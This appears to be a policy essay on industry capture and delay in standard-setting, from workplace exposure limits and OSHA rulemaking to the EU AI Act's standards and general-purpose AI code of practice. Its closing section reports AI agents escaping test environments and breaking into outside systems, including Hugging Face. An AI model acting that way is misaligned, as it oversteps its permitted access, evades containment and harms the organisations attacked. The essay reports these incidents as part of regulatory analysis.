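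The plastic manufacturer appealed within the association and lost because the steel producers had technically followed the association's rules. The manufacturer then sued under antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected the steel producers' argument that they had merely been lobbying for a law. Companies are fairly free to petition a legislature, but the Court would not extend that protection to people with a financial interest who decide a vote in a private association.

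In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company used an interpretation of a safety rule against a competitor without needing to change the rule. The society publishes a safety code for boilers, and a small firm called Hydrolevel had started selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice-president of the leading manufacturer of these devices was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The society passed the question to the chairman, who prepared the answer. The manufacturer's salesmen then showed the answer to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

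Hydrolevel was out of business by the time the Supreme Court held the society liable. The society's leaders had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the Court reasoned that the society had lent these volunteers its reputation and was best placed to stop them from abusing it.

Antitrust law somewhat deters industry from capturing standards, but it mainly helps injured competitors. Hydrolevel could show that it had lost sales because of a letter, whereas a worker who breathed vinyl chloride at the committee's limit had no business loss to show.

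### Equal seats in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Commission, which started work in 1974, had a much better claim to balance than ACGIH. Ministers chose three members after consulting employers' organisations and three after consulting unions, and most of the others came from local government. The commission proposed regulations and oversaw the inspectors.

Asbestos was the commission's hardest test. It inherited a limit of two fibres per millilitre of air, which hygienists had derived largely from the health records of one company's factory in Rochdale. Later studies of the same workforce found much more disease. In 1976 the commission set up an advisory committee, which in 1979 recommended halving the limit for white asbestos, the most common kind. The change took effect only in 1983, a few months after a television documentary about a woman dying of an asbestos-related cancer caused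 a public outcry. Britain banned white asbestos in 1999.

The historian Geoffrey Tweedale, who studied the Rochdale company's internal papers, describes regulators who depended on the industry for evidence and were slow to confront it. The commission's defenders can point to its licensing of asbestos removal firms and the bans on blue and brown asbestos in the 1980s. They can also argue that employers found it harder to resist rules their own representatives had accepted. ACGIH's record was worse in at least one respect, since it adopted the two-fibre limit in 1980, 11 years after Britain.

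Both sides have a point, but equal representation could not make up for missing evidence. The union representatives, like everyone else, had to work from a limit based on a company's records. Some unions also had members whose jobs depended on asbestos, so the unions' interests sometimes overlapped with the industry's.

### Which remedies would have worked

Balance rules would have changed little in these cases. ACGIH's company consultants officially had no votes to limit. The two officers in the Hydrolevel case came from an insurer and a manufacturer, so a cap on each interest would have allowed both. The electrical code's expert panel made the decision the plastic manufacturer wanted, but the steel producers overturned it at a meeting anyone could join. A waiting period for new voters would have worked better there, since the margin was four votes and the producers had brought in 230 people.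 The association now requires voters to have been members for about six months.

Open records would have helped most with the exposure limits. Castleman and Ziem had to use old files and leaked minutes to find out who had drafted what, because ACGIH would not release its minutes. But a body can make its records look better without improving its rules. After the criticism, ACGIH removed references to unpublished company information from its explanations and cited only published work. Yet it had not examined the limits themselves in the previous five years for 85 per cent of the substances whose explanations it revised in 1991.

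Under a stricter rule, standard-setters would ignore any evidence that outsiders can't inspect. That rule alone would have left 15 substances with no basis for a limit, which might have benefited their manufacturers. It works only if someone can force a company to hand over its data or set a cautious limit until it does.

In the early 1990s, ACGIH's committee members did not have to disclose, even to the association, who paid them as consultants. ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now covers apparent conflicts as well as real ones and provides for disclosure during a member's term. Disclosure is useful, but everybody already knew that Torkelson worked for Dow, so the committee needed a rule against assigning him Dow's products.

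NIOSH's scientists had neutral, public funding, and their recommendations were generally stricter than ACGIH's. But OSHA was free to prefer ACGIH's private list, and mostly did. The public money would have been more useful if OSHA had been required to answer each of NIOSH's objections. Even a modest sum could have improved ACGIH's work by paying someone to check the references.

An appeal can correct a bad decision, but it takes time and lawyers. The plastic manufacturer waited eight years for a Supreme Court ruling. Industry can also use appeals to resist stricter limits, as a formaldehyde trade group did in 1991 under ACGIH's by-laws.

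### The same routes in AI

AI companies have even more control over evidence than the chemical companies had. A university could buy vinyl chloride and test it on rats, but it can't examine the inner workings of a closed model unless the lab agrees. The Council on Foreign Relations essay on a FINRA-style regulator notes that labs grant such access under non-disclosure agreements, so an evaluator might find a danger and be unable to tell the standards committee about it.

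A lab's statement that its internal tests found no dangerous ability resembles the claim that "industrial experience has been good". A committee would need to know how many times the testers tried, which tools the model had and what would have counted as a failure. If they tried an attack 20 times and it never worked, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). After 1,000 failed attempts, that upper limit falls to 0.3 per cent.

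A committee should also ask for the thresholds each lab uses internally. If a lab restricts its own staff's use of a model once the model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, the lab should have to justify a looser public standard. It would have been useful to ask chemical companies for the same explanation in the 1960s. Without it, an AI committee could easily do what the hygienists did and set the standard at whatever the labs already achieve.

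Who holds the seats still matters, and critics of FINRA's board and of the European committee on AI standards are right to count them. But capping each interest at one third of the seats has the same weakness here as on the solvent committee. Labs, cloud computing companies and business customers could count as three interests and fill every seat, even though some of the largest cloud companies own shares in labs. A better rule would group members by who pays them and by ownership ties, so that a lab and its main investor count as one interest.

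Experts are harder to replace, since so many work for the labs. It is dangerous to let them judge their own employer's product, as the exposure limits show, or a competitor's, as the Hydrolevel case shows. With only a handful of frontier labs, almost every expert in the industry has one of these conflicts. Lab engineers could still give evidence and answer questions in public, but people who don't work for any of the labs would have to draft the standard, interpret it and decide who has passed.

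Those people would also need computing power. Labs could fund it, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, under the Council on Foreign Relations proposal to let them pay for test equipment but not safety specifications. The Saranac experiments suggest that whoever pays for a test should also have no say in whether the result is made public. Details that would help someone misuse the model could be withheld, but an official outside the lab should decide which ones.

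## Whether negotiators can keep pace with the technology

Most remedies for capture slow a committee down, because someone has to check the companies' data, outsiders need time to read the records, and objectors need a hearing. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for ladders. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following summer. A committee that spent two years developing a sound test might finish after people had stopped using the model it was designed for.

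### OSHA's 93 months

Some of the best measurements of delay come from American workplace safety. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the auditors who work for Congress, timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months from OSHA's first public notice to the final rule, and about 54 of those months passed before OSHA published a proposal. The auditors also found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed only about two thirds of the time OSHA did, and the Transportation Department half of it or less, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

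The slowest standard, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years. Revae Moran, who directed the study, couldn't establish why, because nobody had documented the reasons (Safety+Health's *A delayed process*).

The causes of delay were clearer for most standards. Since 1980, Congress and successive presidents have added steps to the process. OSHA must show that each affected industry can meet a standard and afford it, so its staff visit workplaces, usually only with the employer's permission. A survey takes at least a year to design and get approved, and a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Courts also demand stronger evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. The political appointees who run OSHA typically stay for about three years and tend to change its priorities, so an average standard has to survive two changes of leadership.

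OSHA can work faster, but the results have not always lasted. The quickest standard in the study, the 1989 update of the exposure limits, took 15 months, and an appeals court threw it out. OSHA also finished an ergonomics rule within a year of proposing it, after assigning it nearly 50 staff instead of the usual five, but Congress cancelled it. These are the only two health standards in the study that a court or Congress struck down entirely.

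Slow rulemaking also harms people. After industrial dust explosions killed workers in several plants, federal accident investigators recommended an OSHA rule to prevent them. Two years later, with no rule in place, sugar dust exploded at a Georgia refinery and killed 14 people, as a witness told the Senate HELP Committee in 2012. Iron dust killed five more workers at another plant three years after the refinery explosion.

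### Does negotiation save time?

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking thought it would shorten this process, because parties who had settled their differences early would have less to fight about later. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested this claim on all 35 rules that federal agencies had completed this way by the end of 1996. The rules took an average of 835 days from the announcement of the talks to the final rule. A rule on opening drawbridges over the Chicago River took 179 days, while one on protecting farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, during which one of the parties walked out.

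Since these subjects have little in common, Coglianese looked more closely at the EPA, which had negotiated the most rules. An earlier study had credited negotiation with saving the agency 11 months, but it included only four negotiated rules. The EPA's 12 completed negotiations averaged 1,013 days, compared with 1,108 for its more substantial rules in general. Even this three-month saving may not be real, because Coglianese's method missed up to four months of preparation before the official announcement. When he added three unfinished negotiations, the saving disappeared.

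Coglianese also checked the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits. Officials and scholars had often repeated that 80 per cent of EPA rules ended up in court. He traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. Court records showed challenges to 26 per cent of the rules the EPA issued from 1987 to 1991, and to 35 per cent of its significant rules under two major statutes. Opponents had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules.

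With only twelve rules, these figures don't show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of a challenge, six or more would face one about 21 per cent of the time. But the figures are evidence against a government review's claim that negotiation cut the rate to 20 per cent, because at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

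Harter replied in 2000, and later repeated his main points on a panel whose transcript appears in FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* He said negotiation made rulemaking a third faster, and that publication dates hid the saving. His main example was a rule on cleaner gasoline. The EPA announced the standard six months after the committee finished, so oil companies could start planning their refineries, but the final rule appeared years later. (Harter remembered the gap between the talks and the final rule as four years. By Coglianese's dates, the whole process took three.)

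Harter said that four or five other rules had similar gaps. If five of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules each included two years of such waiting, subtracting it would reduce their average from 1,013 days to about 709, roughly a third less than 1,108. His figure is possible, but only if ordinary rules had no such gaps. With ordinary rules, too, companies often know the main contents long before the rule is final, so a fair comparison would subtract the waiting from both groups.

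Harter pointed out that the Clean Air Act gives companies only a short time to challenge a rule, so they may sue just to protect their position while they settle details. He also claimed that no court had ever reviewed the substance of a rule that followed the negotiators' agreement. This explains cases like the gasoline rule, which the EPA adjusted to settle several challenges, including one from tank truck operators who'd had no seat at the talks. It's less convincing for a rule on asbestos in schools. An asbestos trade association signed the negotiators' statement and then sued, and the court heard full arguments before it upheld the rule. Harter could answer that the statement recorded only a limited agreement.

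Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected all these criticisms. His evidence against the claim that negotiation generally saves time holds up well, but Harter's examples show that negotiation can break a particular deadlock. In one example, two courts had overturned an agency's rule and Congress had forbidden the agency to spend money on another. Negotiators took six months from their first meeting to a final rule. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, similarly recommend negotiation when the right parties are easy to identify and likely to make concessions, and when the ordinary process has stalled.

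Neither side can fully rule out that agencies chose unusual rules to negotiate. Harter says they picked the hardest ones, which would make negotiation look slow. But the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies must by law consider whether a committee is likely to agree within a fixed period. That should favour easier rules. The same review describes a study in which participants in negotiated rulemaking were happier with the information they got than people who had commented on ordinary rules. The participants in negotiated rulemaking also had to attend many more meetings.

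### The crane committee

Bargaining can take up only a small part of the time needed to make a rule. In July 2002, OSHA announced that it would negotiate a rule on construction cranes. A committee of crane makers, building firms, unions, insurers and others first met a year later and agreed on a detailed text by July 2004. OSHA did not publish the proposal until October 2008, and it published the final rule in August 2010.

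| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Announcement to first meeting | 12 |
| Negotiation | 12 |
| Agreement to published proposal | 51 |
| Proposal to final rule | 22 |
| Total | 97 |

The rule took slightly longer than OSHA's average, although the negotiations took up only about an eighth of that time. After the talks, OSHA had to explain each provision, estimate the costs and show that employers could comply. It didn't convene its panel of small businesses until 2006, two years after the agreement. Then it had to get the proposal through White House review, invite comments and hold a hearing.

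OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 22 deaths a year. At that rate, it would have prevented about 130 deaths if it had been in force during the 73 months between the agreement and the final rule, although no agency could have eliminated the delay entirely. In the spring of 2008, two crane collapses in New York killed nine people.

The agency had less reason to hurry than the negotiators did. It had no deadline for publishing the crane rule, and its economists and lawyers were also needed for other work. Harter described an agency that spent four years rewriting an agreement its own head had approved. An observer thought the new version was dangerous, and the negotiators eventually persuaded that agency to restore the original. An AI committee could have the same problem if the government receiving its text wasn't ready to act on it.

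Some of the later work was useful, because even a quick agreement among well-informed parties can contain a mistake. The committee had wanted crane operators to be certified for the type and capacity of crane they used. After the rule came out, many people in the industry objected that capacity had little to do with skill. OSHA postponed the requirement and, in 2018, dropped the part about capacity.

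### Why each side waits

Other negotiations stall before there is any text to approve. Harter called a negotiated rule a truce "in a war of attrition". Economists also use the term "war of attrition" for a contest in which each side hopes the other will give up first.

Suppose two sides want different versions of a rule. Each side gains D if it gets its own version instead of yielding, and loses c for each month of delay. If the other side has a chance h of yielding in the next month, waiting that month gains h × D on average and loses c, so a side is indifferent between yielding and waiting when h = c/D. In the symmetric equilibrium, both sides follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing its own, so each yields at this rate. Since either side can end the dispute by yielding, it ends at a rate of 2c/D per month and lasts D/(2c) months on average.

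If winning is worth $60 million and delay costs each side $2.5 million a month (invented figures), each side has about a 4 per cent chance of yielding in any month, and the dispute lasts 12 months on average. By then each side has lost $30 million to delay, so together they have lost as much as the winner gains. If winning becomes worth $240 million and the monthly cost stays the same, the average rises to four years. About one in seven disputes lasts more than twice the average, even if nobody is unreasonable.

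In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe found evidence of this effect at the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards. The volunteers decide by "rough consensus", and between 1993 and 2003 they took longer and longer to agree on standards as the internet changed from an academic network into a large business.

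More complicated technology could also explain the slowdown. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that went through much the same process but were only informational, so companies had less reason to fight over them. He measured commercial interest partly by the share of participants who wrote from company email addresses. Greater commercial participation went with longer delays for standards, but the informational documents did not show the same pattern. This is good evidence that the money at stake slowed the committees, because complexity should have delayed both kinds of document.

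AI labs have far more at stake than most of those companies did. If a safety test favoured one lab's methods, its rivals might have to rebuild their systems or release them late. A lab also loses little from delay if it can keep selling its model during the talks.

### Do Not Track

When one side loses nothing by delay, talks may never end in agreement. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages and browsers, learned this with Do Not Track, a simple signal a browser could send to tell websites that its user did not want to be tracked online. The consortium set up a working group in September 2011 to decide what a website should do when it received the signal.

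The group included advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates. The Federal Trade Commission had supported the idea, and in February 2012 an alliance of advertising companies promised at a White House event to respect the signal. But Congress had passed no law that would apply if the group failed.

The members couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring how many people saw an advertisement. Privacy advocates thought this would let companies record much the same information as before, and would only stop them from showing targeted advertisements. Microsoft then announced that the next version of its browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers said a default signal didn't express a user's choice, so they shouldn't have to obey it.

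Jonathan Mayer, a prominent privacy advocate, resigned in July 2013, and the advertising alliance left in September. The group continued without them but closed in January 2019, after 88 months, because too few websites had adopted its work. In the attrition model, the advertisers had no reason to yield because their monthly cost was zero or less, since they could keep tracking as long as there was no standard.

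Global Privacy Control, a later browser signal, did better than Do Not Track because a law supported it. A group of technologists, publishers and privacy organisations launched it in 2020. California requires businesses to let people opt out of the sale of their data, and under its regulations a suitable browser signal counts as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. The technology was almost the same, but California had already decided the question on which the Do Not Track group had spent years.

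### Europe's AI standards committee

The European Union passed its AI Act before the standards meant to support it existed, and then had to wait for them. The Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run medical devices. It describes most of these duties in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty, once the European Commission has approved the standard and published a reference to it.

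CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, is writing the standards. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send the experts and cast the votes. European organisations for trade unions, consumers and small firms can take part but not vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members in a January 2025 report. It found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent for civil society.

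In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. The deadline was ambitious because writing standards often takes three years, and the EU had not yet agreed the final text of the Act during the first part of the work. The committee also couldn't simply copy existing international standards, because those mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

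After the committee missed the deadline, the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures in October 2025. Small groups of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published without the usual second vote if national bodies approved it at the public comment stage. The first draft, on quality management, went out for comment that month. The boards aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late.

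These measures save time partly by reducing the opportunities to object. A large company can put someone in a small drafting group and follow its work every week, but a consumer organisation with one employee covering all of AI may see the text only when it comes out for comment. That organisation no longer has a later chance to influence the final vote.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. This was fair to companies that would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how, but it also gave those who disliked the duties up to 16 months' delay because the committee hadn't finished. There's no need to suspect anyone of stalling, as the task was hard and most of the experts were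 volunteers, but the next committee will know that missing a deadline can delay the law as well as the standard.

If the committee doesn't deliver its standards, the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same legal presumption. To use this power quickly, the Commission would need enough engineers to write its own draft, but many of the obvious candidates already sit on JTC 21.

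### Measured against model releases

Frontier models change much faster than most of the systems JTC 21 is writing about. Working backwards from December 2026 shows what negotiators would have known when they began work on a standard finished that month.

| If the standard took as long as | Months | It began in | The state of AI then |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average OSHA standard | 93 | March 2019 | A month after OpenAI announced GPT-2 |
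| OSHA standards with an outside timetable | 55 | May 2022 | Six months before ChatGPT |
| The EPA's negotiated rules | 33 | March 2024 | Six months before OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| The crane negotiations alone | 12 | December 2025 | The month of GPT-5.2 |

Drafters would update their text as they went, so a standard begun in 2019 would not have to be limited to systems like GPT-2. But each important change in the technology could reopen questions they had settled. A committee that had agreed on how to test a chatbot would have had to start again to agree on tests for agents that work for hours by themselves.

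Rivals can negotiate a standard in about a year. The crane committee needed 12 months, and a mixed group of experts and companies drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI in a little over nine. But each lab may release two or three new models even in nine months, so negotiators have to choose subjects that will stay relevant. A duty to let outsiders test a model before release could stay useful for a decade, while a list of test questions might last a few months.

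### Deadlines, defaults and revision

Outside deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Nine of the 58 OSHA standards in the GAO study had timetables set by Congress or a court. These took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. Part of the difference is probably because Congress is more likely to set a deadline when a rule is urgent or nearly finished. For at least three of the nine, Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures. In 2000, for example, it gave OSHA six months to revise its rule on needle injuries and specified the changes.

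In a war of attrition, a deadline works only if something happens when it passes. In the dispute where winning is worth $60 million and delay costs each side $2.5 million a month, suppose a regulator will impose a compromise worth $30 million to each side after six months. Waiting costs each side at most $15 million, so both will wait, and the dispute will last six months instead of an average of 12. To get an agreement sooner, the regulator has to threaten a rule that both sides like less than a deal they could make themselves. To make the threat believable, it needs to have a draft ready before the talks begin.

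The crane rule suggests that the agency needs a deadline as much as the negotiators do. A law could give the agency 90 days to adopt an agreed text or publish its reasons for refusing. If it did neither, the text could take effect provisionally, although constitutional limits on private rule-making might require an official to approve it first.

Interim standards can protect people while the parties argue. American agencies sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and remains open to comment and revision. OSHA can also issue emergency standards when workers face grave danger, but this power has been of little use. Of the nine it issued by 1983, courts blocked five at least in part. For the last, on asbestos, OSHA estimated that six months of stricter limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA must also produce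 a permanent standard within six months of issuing an emergency one, although its permanent standards usually take years. It had issued no more emergency standards by the time of the GAO study.

The American mine safety agency has a similar power and had used it five times since 1987 without a legal challenge. It regulates one industry, and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so it already has much of the evidence it needs. An AI regulator with permanent staff inside a few labs would resemble the mine agency more than OSHA.

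An interim rule also changes which side is under more pressure to settle. In the earlier testing example, each week of tests costs a lab $10 million. If the lab wants a two-week standard and an interim rule requires six, it pays an extra $40 million for every model it releases before the talks finish. A lenient interim rule has the opposite effect, and could easily become permanent because the labs would have no reason to replace it.

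Scheduled revision makes mistakes less harmful, but the schedule has to suit the subject. The EPA must review certain air pollution standards at least every eight years. OSHA has no such duty, and by 2012 it had not updated most of the private consensus standards it adopted in its first two years. An employer that followed the current version of a private standard could therefore be breaking the law, which still referred to the old one. Eight years would be far too long for AI tests, which the standards body Hassabis proposes would revise about every quarter. Legislators could set the lasting duties and let a technical body update the tests, much as Norwegian law sets goals for oil wells and an industry standard supplies the details.

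Frequent revision may also make the first agreement easier to reach. If winning a five-year rule is worth $60 million, winning a one-year rule might be worth $12 million. If disputes cost the same per month, the average one would last 2.4 months instead of 12. The parties would have to negotiate again every year, so over five years they could spend just as long arguing. But the public would get its first rule almost ten months sooner, and the old rule could stay in force during each later dispute.

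The parties have reason to fight over whether a standard stays in force while they negotiate its replacement. If it expires unless they renew it, a lab that dislikes it only has to prolong the talks until the expiry date. If it continues until they replace it, a lab with a better test has to persuade the others to adopt that test, and may have to keep using an obsolete one until they agree. A regulator could let the lab use the new test early, provided the lab first shows an independent evaluator that it finds at least as many dangerous failures as the old one.

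## Whether a mixed body can write sound technical rules: the EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, separately from the high-risk systems whose harmonised standards are late. Companies that sell the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce their "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act states these duties in a few lines, without specifying how long to test a model or how quickly to report an incident. The EU therefore had a mixed group write a code of practice with the details, and no other attempt at multistakeholder rules for frontier AI has gone as far.

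### A thousand participants and thirteen authors

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code existed by August, the European Commission could write common rules itself. The duties would begin on 2 August 2025 with or without a code, so no company could postpone them by prolonging the talks.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, invited anyone with a relevant interest to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants did, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). They included model developers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. But 13 independent experts drafted the text, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety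 and security. Its chairs were Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, both AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. For the last round, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promised a survey and separate workshops for model providers. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

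This was consultation by the ILO's definition. The participants had no vote, and the chairs could settle disputes by choosing the wording themselves, which is largely why they finished so quickly. The drawback was that taking part did not commit anyone to the result.

The companies did have one source of bargaining power, since they could refuse to sign the code. If every large lab had refused, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's own method of compliance from scratch. Campaign groups had nothing comparable to withhold. Reporters Without Borders left in March 2025, complaining that the draft ignored threats to reliable information, and the drafting went on without it. In April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that the companies had privileged access to the chairs through workshops.

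The chairs had good reason to meet the labs, because only the labs could tell them whether a proposed test would work on an unreleased model. But a company could also use the meeting to claim that an inconvenient test was impossible, and no campaigner would be there to question the claim.

Industry wasn't satisfied either. A week before the code's publication, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French lab Mistral AI, asked the Commission to delay important parts of the Act for two years. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

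In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs admitted to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They still called the chapter the world's best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards.

### One model, from risk list to incident report

Suppose a lab that has signed the code is preparing to release a new model. It must first list what could go wrong, including four compulsory risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with large cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. The lab must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

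The lab then decides how much risk it will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. One tier might be the ability to guide a novice through most steps of making a dangerous virus. The lab has to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk is unacceptable, the lab can't proceed until it has added safeguards and reassessed the model.

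Evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, and they must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the lab's own scenarios. They also need enough computing power and time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it is no more dangerous than one the lab has already assessed or the lab can't find anyone qualified despite an early search.

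The lab gives the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead by the day of release. If the Office considers the lab to be acting in good faith, the lab can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it supplies those reasons without delay. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, complained that regulators would learn about a dangerous model only when it was already on sale.

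After release, the lab must offer some independent evaluators free access, including to a version with as few safeguards as possible. It promises not to retaliate if they publish what they find, and it normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days. If something goes badly wrong, these deadlines apply from the time the lab learns of its model's involvement:

| What the model helped to cause | Initial report due within |
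|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough for the reporting deadline to start running. The lab then provides updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and explains the root cause in a final report.

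### What changed between the drafts

The safety rules shrank from 16 commitments in March to 10 in July, mainly because the chairs merged some of them. The drafts don't record who asked for each change, but some of the arguments were public.

The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protecting fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final text partly reversed the change by requiring companies to consider discrimination when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. A company can still drop it after concluding, for instance, that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. The narrower list is reasonable, since whether a model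 discriminates often depends on how a bank, for example, uses it. The legislators' complaint was also reasonable, because voters had given the chairs no mandate to decide which rights deserved a compulsory test.

Whistleblowers lost more. The third draft included a separate commitment by companies not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. The final text lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", alongside staff surveys. The chairs thought existing legal protection was inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which it launched in November 2025.

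The third draft of the code would have had outsiders assess a model's systemic risks as a whole, including through tests, but the final text only requires them to carry out tests. An outsider might therefore establish that a model can write a working cyberattack, while the lab decides whether that is acceptable. Trade groups had objected that the Act itself didn't require outside assessment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same dispute in the United States, where legislators removed compulsory outside testing from the California and New York laws before passing them, though Illinois kept it.

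Experts supported keeping outsiders involved. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible safety measures. Depending on the risk, between 62 and 87 per cent agreed that outside audits before release would be effective. Slightly more, 70 to 91 per cent, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. These are opinions about measures few companies had fully tried, so they can't show how well audits work. But they do suggest that the chairs kept the measures specialists valued most, even under pressure from the companies.

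### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first 26 companies to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Mistral AI was also among them, although it had asked for a delay a few weeks earlier. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI had criticised the copyright rules as excessive and signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

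The number of signatories is weak evidence about safety, because many are small companies and the chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years, and wanted the Commission to update the threshold so that the rules would still apply only to the most advanced models.

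Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the preamble by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, so it protects a company less than a harmonised standard would. The benefit of signing is mostly practical. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories followed the code. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but has to persuade the regulator that its own method is adequate.

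This probably explains why companies that disliked the code signed it. The AI Act already existed, so they could choose only how to comply, like the lab in the testing example that was certain to face an eight-week law.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone, with pay high enough to compete for people from the labs.

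The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints, including one for companies that build on these models, and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing.

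By then it had a difficult case. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also got into the systems of three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

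According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both labs voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintained that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

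The code covers more than the lawyers think the Act does. Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious breaches within five days. But Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, points out that the code creates no legal obligations beyond those in the Act. If the exemption covers an escape during testing, the AI Office could find that a lab had broken its promise and still be unable to fine it.

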